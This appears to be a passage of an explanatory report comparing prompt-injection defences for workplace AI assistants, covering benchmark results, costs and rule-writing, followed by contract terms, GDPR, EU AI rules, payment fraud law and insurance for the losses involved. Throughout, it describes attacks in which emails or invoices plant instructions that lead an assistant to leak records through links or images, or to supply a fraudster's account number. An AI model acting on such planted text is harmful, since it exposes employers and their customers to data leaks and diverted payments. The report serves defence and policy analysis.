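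The next table shows the three teams' results. AgentDyn is a newer benchmark whose tasks more often require an agent to change its plan as it works.

| Tested by | Benchmark and model | Design | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | No defence | 63.5% | 30.7% |
| | | CaMeL | 30.0% | 0% |
| | | AgentSys | 64.4% | 0.8% |
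| Ma and colleagues | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | No defence | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| | | ROPE | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| Lim and colleagues | AgentDojo, average of three models | No defence | 54.0% | 30.5% |
| | | ROPE | 39.5% | 0.5% |
| | | SPILLWAY | 52.2% | 0% |

Each team found that its own design offered the best balance. Lim and colleagues gave ROPE a weaker model for choosing rules than ROPE's own team had used, which partly explains its low completion rate in their test. With the original model, Claude Opus 4.8, ROPE did better but still completed fewer tasks under attack than SPILLWAY, and it let attacks through in three of seven test suites.

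SPILLWAY's results also call for some caution, partly because its software includes a rule that removes the benchmark's standard attack template, which probably helped the agent finish its tasks under attack. In a test on one model, the destination check stopped every redirected action even without that rule. Lim and colleagues also replayed attacks that other researchers had developed, including some from an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which succeeded 0.6 per cent of the time. But nobody in that study repeatedly adjusted an attack against SPILLWAY itself, so it has not undergone the kind of adaptive test that ROPE and AgentSys did.

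The designs also differ in how much computation and time they need. In Wen and colleagues' test, the unprotected agent processed 0.82 million tokens, AgentSys 3.25 million and CaMeL 6.09 million. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes CaMeL's slowness to writing and running a program, correcting its errors and making extra calls to the quarantined model. ROPE needs one extra model call per task to choose its rules. SPILLWAY added less than one call and less than half a second per task on the model used for this measurement.

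Other researchers have tried to keep the assistant useful without fixed rules about sources. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reruns a step with suspicious content cleaned up and checks whether the agent still proposes the same action. No attack succeeded in the tests, and the agent completed an average of 76.1 per cent of its tasks under attack. The method depends on how a model behaves when it repeats a step, so these results do not guarantee that it will stop every attack.

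### How much usefulness the rules cost

Studies disagree about how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss on AgentDojo as comparatively modest, but in Wen and colleagues' test CaMeL completed fewer than half as many tasks as the unprotected agent. Ma and colleagues report that it completed none on AgentDyn. The two poor results come from overlapping teams with competing designs. Three of ROPE's five authors also helped to create AgentDyn, and two worked on AgentSys.

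The choice of model probably also matters. CaMeL's planner must write a correct program before it sees any data, and Willison notes that this requires a sophisticated model. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024. The models that makers now use for demanding work would probably complete more tasks under the same rules, though they would also complete more without them.

How much such a design limits an assistant also depends on the assistant's job. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent has to read data before it can choose its steps. Only 5 per cent of the office tasks required this, compared with about 44 per cent in banking and 43 per cent in Slack. An assistant that mainly finds and summarises email can therefore plan most of its work in advance, while one that handles whatever arrives in an accounts mailbox will more often have to read the messages first.

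### When the user wants the assistant to follow an email

Some requests deliberately ask an assistant to follow instructions written by an outsider. Many AgentDojo banking tasks, for example, tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocks most of these tasks, and Costa and colleagues count this as the intended behaviour. *StepGuard* (2026) notes that AgentDyn includes helpful instructions from third parties, so a defence that rejects all such instructions will do badly on it.

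ROPE can allow some of these requests because the user names the person to trust. In one test, the user said that John had emailed about updating a code repository and asked the agent to follow his instructions. ROPE accepted details from John's authenticated address, while two competing defences failed the task. This approach relies on John still controlling his account, because an attacker who had taken it over could send their own instructions from the same authenticated address.

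Naming a source does not help when anyone could have written the text. In another ROPE test, the user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill using the payment instructions on it. ROPE refused because the account number appeared only on the bill, and it would have refused a false number for the same reason. Across both benchmarks, 83 attack-free tasks failed after ROPE refused details that came only from text an attacker could have written.

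That refusal is reasonable for a first payment to a supplier, since the company should confirm the account anyway. Once the clerk has confirmed it and entered it in a protected register, the assistant can use it for later payments. Applying the same caution to a meeting address or a delivery date would take more time than most mistakes would waste.

### The work of writing rules

Someone has to decide which tools are dangerous, which data is trusted and who may read it. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users would have to write and maintain these policies, and that frequent requests for approval could tire them. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble with such policies himself.

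The maker can do part of this work once for everyone. A rule that money may not go to an account found only in an email would suit most companies. Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 draft the default rules for each set of tools, then reviewed the rules and kept them fixed. Opus's later choices for individual tasks mattered too. When three cheaper models made those choices instead, attacks succeeded between 1.6 and 5.8 per cent of the time. Stopping those models from loosening the defaults cut the rate to zero, but the agent then completed at most 18.3 per cent of its tasks, compared with 36.7 per cent with Opus.

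Other rules depend on facts that only the company knows, such as which register holds confirmed supplier accounts or whether a particular supplier may see a contract. Existing file permissions could supply many of the lists of permitted readers. If a folder were wrongly shared with all staff, its list would still stop outsiders from reading it, but not employees who shouldn't see it.

Nikolaou and colleagues designed CaMeLoT to simplify writing rules and catch violations earlier. It uses a language model to turn requirements in ordinary language into formal rules, then checks CaMeL's whole plan against them before any tool runs. One example rule forbids sending money if untrusted text supplied the recipient or the amount. If a plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows the planner how, so that it can try again. CaMeLoT simplifies programs that contain loops, so it may also reject some safe plans.

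### When the software does not enforce the rule

A proof about a design applies to the finished software only if the software matches the design. According to Ma and colleagues, ROPE requires that sender identities are genuine, that attackers cannot write to trusted records, and that the list of sensitive actions is complete.

Copilot's history suggests that a complete list of actions may be the hardest requirement to meet. A developer who thinks of an answer as only text might not list the images, files and program code through which data leaked in EchoLeak and ReLeak. A quarantined model that summarises an attacker's email together with confidential files could still write a link containing secrets, which would leak when the screen displayed the link. To prevent this, the developer has to apply the rule about permitted readers to images, links and background processing as well as to email.

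The interpreter is another possible weak point. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even restricted Python has features that make security rules harder to enforce, and recommends a language designed for the purpose. Labels can also get lost between systems. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes how a planted instruction in a database can pass from one agent to another. If the first agent does not pass on the label, the second has to treat everything it receives as untrusted.

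Even when implemented correctly, FIDES controls only direct movements of data, so an attacker who can observe which tools the agent uses may learn something from its choices. For example, if the agent visits a public website only when a contract exists, the visit reveals that the contract exists. An attacker could extract a fact this way bit by bit, but stealing a document would be slow.

Despite these weaknesses, fixed rules differ from a classifier. When a programmer adds a missing check, every attack that relied on its absence stops working, however the attacker words the email.

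### Use in commercial assistants

There is little public evidence of adoption. In July 2025 Microsoft listed FIDES and the design patterns as research towards its next generation of defences, while its products relied on narrower fixed blocks and on user approval. Microsoft may have adopted more of this research since. Copilot's later failures in ReLeak do not show whether it has, because a partial or faulty version of such a system could also have leaked the data.

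Likewise, Google DeepMind invented CaMeL, but that is not evidence that Gemini uses it. The clearest commercial example is a much smaller measure, Considus' rule on recipients in its Proton email connector. The rule is similar to SPILLWAY's destination check and has the same weakness.

Companies that build their own agents can adopt published defences without waiting for the large makers. Microsoft has published a tutorial on FIDES, and the code for AgentSys, ROPE and SPILLWAY is public. A company that buys a finished assistant can only ask the maker which rules its software enforces.

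### What would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would come from testing a finished workplace assistant with and without the rules, using the same current model in both versions. Independent researchers who know how the assistant works would attack it for months and get feedback after each attempt. The test would cover images, files and program code as well as email and payments. Meanwhile, employees would use both versions for ordinary work, which would include asking the assistant to follow instructions that a colleague had emailed.

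The test would need many attacks. Lim and colleagues calculate that if none of 105 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With no successes in 2,847 attempts, that limit falls to 0.1 per cent. For fixed rules, the researchers should also inspect the code, because repeating one kind of attack thousands of times would not reveal a route that nobody had tried.

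If no attack could move data or money, and employees completed nearly as much work as before, makers would have little excuse for leaving such rules out. If the assistant became much less useful, employers would have a stronger case for setting different limits for different jobs. The researchers should count false answers separately, because an assistant that passed every test for payments and leaks could still show the clerk the wrong account number.

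## Who answers for a loss under contracts and the law

The party that could most easily have prevented a loss does not always have to pay for it. When a planted instruction exposes a company's customer records or diverts a payment, the company usually bears the cost first and then has to find someone to recover it from. No published court judgment or regulator's decision appears to settle who pays after an indirect prompt injection, so the outcome depends on contracts and on laws written for other kinds of loss.

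### Where the shared-responsibility models put injection

Large cloud providers publish "shared-responsibility models", which divide security work between the provider and the customer. Microsoft's version divides an AI service into three layers: the platform that runs the AI model, the application that assembles the context and connects to other tools, and the way people use the result. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security. Microsoft's version does not mention prompt injection, but it makes the application layer responsible for inspecting the content sent to the AI model and the AI model's interactions with plugins and data connectors.

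In its *Artificial Intelligence overview*, Microsoft accepts "operational responsibility for the full application stack" of Copilot, including the safety systems, so it is mainly responsible for keeping planted instructions from taking effect there. Customers manage access, classify their data, train their staff and have people review the assistant's output. The customer is therefore partly responsible for a false account number in an answer.

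Amazon Web Services (AWS) is much more explicit. Its *Prompt injection security* states that responsibility for preventing prompt injection "lies with the customer" on Bedrock, its service for building AI applications. It compares the problem to SQL injection, where AWS supplies a secure database and the customer has to write safe code. The comparison is weaker if David C is right that language models have no equivalent of the fix for SQL injection.

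The two companies disagree less than these statements suggest, because Bedrock is a set of components for building AI applications and Copilot is a finished product. A company that builds its own assistant on Microsoft's platform also takes on more of the work, and Microsoft makes customers responsible for the design and use of any agent they create. Google Cloud likewise expects customers to secure the applications they run on its agent platform. An employer that builds an agent instead of buying one can therefore take on much of the responsibility for prompt injection.

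Even for finished products, the division of responsibility between vendor and customer is open to interpretation. According to the security consultancy Bridewell, Microsoft's model for Security Copilot, an assistant for security teams, leaves customers to mitigate the risk of prompt injection. In its general account of Copilot, Microsoft seems to divide responsibility more evenly.

### What the contracts promise

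A shared-responsibility model describes how work is divided between the provider and the customer, but the contract determines what the customer can recover if the provider does its share badly. The table compares a 2025 copy of Microsoft's standard Customer Agreement with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement. Large customers may have negotiated different terms.

| | Microsoft | OpenAI |
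|---|---|---|
| Main warranty for the online service | It will meet its service-level agreement | It will match its documentation in all material respects |
| Usual limit on what the customer can recover | 12 months' subscription fees for the product concerned | Everything the customer paid OpenAI in the previous 12 months |
| Lost profits and other indirect losses | Excluded | Excluded, unless OpenAI broke its security or confidentiality commitments |
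| Claims by outsiders that the maker will defend | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |

ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that the version of OpenAI's agreement dated 1 January 2026 kept the 12-month limit.

Under the exception for OpenAI's security commitments, a customer can claim indirect losses such as lost profits if OpenAI breaks those commitments, but the total is still capped at 12 months' payments. OpenAI promises to follow certain security measures but doesn't promise to prevent every leak, so a successful injection would not by itself prove that OpenAI broke its commitments.

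Microsoft's agreement normally removes the limit on liability for breaches of confidentiality, except those involving customer data, which is what an assistant is most likely to leak. Microsoft also warrants that installed software will work substantially as documented, but warrants only that online services will meet their service-level agreements. A customer who relied on Microsoft's description of the code sandbox before ReLeak might therefore have no claim under the warranty and need another legal basis.

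Either company loses the protection of the liability limit if it acts with gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A customer could argue that leaving a known leak open for three months was grossly negligent. That would be hard to prove if the maker had been working on a repair throughout, and no court appears to have considered the question.

The contract can also shift liability to the customer. Microsoft's agreement requires the customer to defend Microsoft against third-party claims that the customer's use of a product broke the law or harmed someone. If people whose records had leaked through Copilot sued Microsoft, Microsoft could try to make the customer defend the claim. The customer would reply that a flaw in the product caused the harm, not the customer's use of it.

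Terms for agents that act on their own are stricter still. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make the customer responsible for the actions that agentic features take, the content they share and the transactions they make. The customer must also supervise these features in proportion to the possible consequences. The terms contain no exception for an agent that has followed an attacker's instructions. Customers use third-party apps connected to ChatGPT at their own risk.

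Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) finds the same pattern across the industry. The law firm notes that AI suppliers usually disclaim responsibility for an agent that wrongly authorises a payment, even when the customer has configured it correctly. It advises customers to ask for higher liability limits, wider indemnities and access to logs, but says this may not be possible for off-the-shelf tools. A small company buying Copilot will probably have to accept the standard terms. Microsoft also changes those terms, and its *Summary of Changes* (2026) records a 15 November revision to its terms on AI output.

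### A leak of customer records

Suppose the attacker's invoice email makes the assistant send out a list of the company's customers, with their addresses and order histories. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats the company as the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data. The assistant's maker is normally a "processor", which handles the data on the company's behalf.

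Article 32 of the GDPR requires both the controller and the processor to take security measures appropriate to the risk, but it does not require them to prevent every breach. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, that a successful attack does not prove that the controller's measures were inadequate. The controller must still prove that they were adequate. An employer that had restricted sensitive folders and recorded its reasons for connecting the assistant to outside mail would find this much easier than one that had left every setting at its default.

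The employer must report the breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the employer must also tell the people affected. The maker must notify the employer without undue delay. Microsoft promises to do so within 72 hours of declaring a security incident. If Microsoft takes a long time to investigate before declaring an incident, the employer may learn of a leak well after Microsoft first saw signs of it.

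Customers whose records leaked can claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR, including for distress. A controller escapes liability only if it proves it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. A processor is liable if it broke the GDPR's rules for processors or ignored the controller's lawful instructions. When both are responsible, a customer can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can recover the other's share.

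The limit in the contract between employer and maker does not bind those customers, because they never agreed to it. It may matter later, when the employer tries to recover the maker's share, because the maker would probably argue that the limit applies to that claim too.

The UK's version of the GDPR keeps largely the same duties. In March 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office fined Advanced Computer Software Group, a supplier to the National Health Service, £3.07 million after a ransomware attack. It was the regulator's first fine on a processor under these rules. The case shows that the regulator can fine a supplier for its own poor security even when the data belongs to the supplier's customers, although it did not involve AI.

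The US has no general federal equivalent. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, including misleading promises about security. Every state has a breach notification law. These laws typically require the business that owns the data to notify the people affected, and require its suppliers to notify the business. Many apply only to particular kinds of information, such as Social Security or bank account numbers, so a leaked list of names and orders might not trigger them.

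### EU rules on AI and digital products

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal rule about injection. It requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to resist outsiders who try to change their outputs or behaviour by exploiting weaknesses, which includes planting instructions. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for those uses, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as December 2027. An assistant that summarises email and finds files is usually outside the rule.

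An employer that uses a general assistant to rank job applicants may have changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one without realising it. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, the employer could then take on the legal duties of the system's provider, including the one on cybersecurity.

The Act separately requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to adequately secure those models and the computers they run on. This requirement does not guarantee to an employer that an assistant built on such a model will ignore a malicious email.

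The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of its requirements start on 11 December 2027, but its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how they can protect themselves.

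The Act covers a hosted service, such as an AI assistant, only if the manufacturer designed it as part of a product and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. Copilot may qualify where it works inside the installed version of Word, but an assistant that employees use only through a website probably does not. Such services fall mainly under NIS2, a directive that requires cloud providers to manage security risks and report significant incidents.

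The duty to report a flaw also depends on evidence that an attacker has used it. Without such evidence for EchoLeak or ReLeak, the Act would probably not have required Microsoft to report either flaw while customers waited for a fix, even if the Act had covered Copilot throughout.

The new Product Liability Directive seems more promising because it treats software as a product, including AI and software that customers use over the internet. A manufacturer must pay for damage caused by a defect even if nobody proves negligence, and a cybersecurity weakness can count as a defect. EU countries must apply the directive to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

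But only a natural person can claim under the directive, so an employer cannot. It covers injury, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover a company's lost payment, and it leaves leaks of personal data to the GDPR. The Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

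### A payment to a fraudster

In the other version of the invoice example, the assistant gives the clerk the attacker's account number and the clerk pays it. The company normally still owes the real supplier, because paying the attacker does not settle the supplier's invoice.

US courts decided similar disputes before AI assistants existed. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a car dealer paid about $736,000 to a fraudster who had taken over the seller's email account. A federal appeals court said who bears the loss should depend on which business was better placed to prevent it. In the invoice example, the attacker writes from an unfamiliar address and the supplier has done nothing wrong, so that test would favour the supplier.

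The bank is also hard to hold liable. The clerk had authority to make the payment and intended to send money to that account, so the law generally treats the payment as authorised, even though the clerk was deceived. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs most business transfers in the US, a company usually bears the loss from a payment it authorised. In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), the UK Supreme Court reached a similar result for customers who instruct their own bank.

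The UK makes an exception for consumers, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten employees. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse them for many domestic payments that a fraudster tricked them into making, up to £85,000 per claim. The scheme does not cover larger companies.

Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number and warn the payer of a mismatch before the transfer. A bank that fails to check may have to refund the money. If the bank gives the warning and a clerk pays anyway, the clerk's company will probably bear the loss. Many accounts departments send payments in batches, and businesses can opt out of the check for these. An employer that uses an assistant to prepare payment lists has a good reason not to opt out.

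The law is less clear if an agent makes the payment itself. In the US, Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers. The lawyer Eliaszadeh, quoted in *AI Agents Can Move Money*, says that no regulator or court has decided whether the regulation covers a payment caused by an injection. A court could treat the payment as unauthorised, as if the attacker had stolen the customer's password, or as authorised, because the customer gave the agent access to the account. A company could not rely on Regulation E either way, because it does not cover business accounts.

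A negligence claim against the assistant's maker would also be difficult because English law and many US states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses and leave businesses to the remedies in their contracts. Those contracts limit what the company using the assistant can recover. In England, a court can refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit in one side's standard terms, but it may hesitate to do so for a business that could have bought insurance or chosen another product.

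### Where each party stands

The table assumes a European company that uses standard contracts and whose assistant does not make payments itself.

| Party | Leak of customer records | Payment to the fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Reports the breach, and may owe fines and compensation | Bears the loss and still owes the supplier |
| Assistant's maker | May owe fines and compensation for its own failures; usually owes the employer no more than a year's fees | Usually owes little or nothing |
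| Mail provider | Liable for its own security failures, but missing one email is weak evidence of one | Usually owes little or nothing |
| Security firm | Depends on its contract and on whether it handled the leaked data | Depends on its contract |
| Employee | Rarely liable to the customers | Rarely liable for an honest mistake, but may face discipline |

Microsoft may supply both the assistant and the email service. Its agreement limits liability separately for each product, so an employer that blamed both Copilot and the mail filter would have a separate limit for each, but would also have to show how each product had failed.

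English law in principle allows an employer to recover a loss from a careless employee, but employers rarely try, and many other countries restrict such claims. Such a claim would be especially unfair if the assistant had hidden the change of account and the company had never required a phone call to confirm it.

### Insurance

In practice, who bears the loss may depend on insurance, since few companies would sue Microsoft to recover a year's subscription fees. No published exclusion appears to name indirect prompt injection, but broader AI exclusions could apply to it. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes.

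Other insurers have done the opposite. In 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition added wording to confirm that its policies cover security failures caused by AI. An employer therefore has to read its own policies. Cyber insurance commonly pays for investigating a leak and notifying customers, but the lost payment may fall under a crime policy or a smaller limit for "social engineering" fraud.

Small differences between cases can decide whether computer fraud insurance covers a loss. In *Apache v. Great American* (2016), fraudsters telephoned and emailed an oil company to change a supplier's bank details. A federal appeals court held that the company's insurance did not cover the loss, because the email was only one step towards payments the company had chosen to make. Two years later, in *American Tooling Center v. Travelers*, another appeals court held that similar insurance did cover payments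 made after fraudulent emails. An assistant that repeats false bank details adds another step between the fraudulent email and the payment, which an insurer could also dispute.

### Should the cheapest preventer pay?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Making that party pay for the harm gives it a reason to prevent the harm whenever prevention costs less.

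There is a strong argument for making the maker pay when data leaks through a flaw in the assistant. Suppose 10,000 companies use an assistant, each has a 0.1 per cent chance of a leak in a given year, and a leak costs $1 million. Their expected losses total $10 million a year, so the maker should fix the flaw if it can do so for $2 million.

Now suppose that each company pays the maker $20,000 a year, and that the contract limits liability to that amount. The maker would expect ten claims of $20,000, or $200,000 in total, so liability alone would give it no financial reason to spend $2 million. Makers have other reasons to repair flaws, including their reputations, and Microsoft repaired EchoLeak and ReLeak without any known claim. But a limit that looks reasonable in one contract can remove most of the incentive when thousands of customers sign the same terms.

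Under the same principle, the employer would bear the loss when the harm is a payment to a false account. A clerk can check the account with the supplier by phone in a few minutes, while the assistant's maker does not know which account is genuine. Which party can prevent a loss most cheaply therefore depends on the kind of harm, and a rule that made one party pay for every injection would be wrong in many cases.

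Liability is hard to assign mainly because several parties often share control over the same loss. The assistant's maker may have left a route open to attackers, while the employer let every employee read the customer database. If either one had to pay for the whole leak, the other would have less reason to fix its own weakness. Mail providers complicate this further, because a filter that catches most attacks reduces the losses that both the maker and the employer can expect.

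A court could divide the loss according to each party's share of the fault, as the GDPR allows between controllers and processors. This would leave every party some incentive to prevent losses, but it requires evidence of what each party did, and the maker holds much of that evidence. An employer that cannot show which email the assistant retrieved, or how the data left, may be unable to prove the maker's share. A contractual right to the assistant's logs could therefore be worth more to the employer than a modest increase in the liability limit.

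Makers can fairly object that higher liability would raise prices for every customer, including those who keep their files in order. Some customers might prefer to buy a cheaper assistant and their own insurance. A large company can make that choice because it can compare the risks and negotiate. A small company often lacks the information to judge the risk and the bargaining power to change the terms, and it cannot repair the assistant itself.
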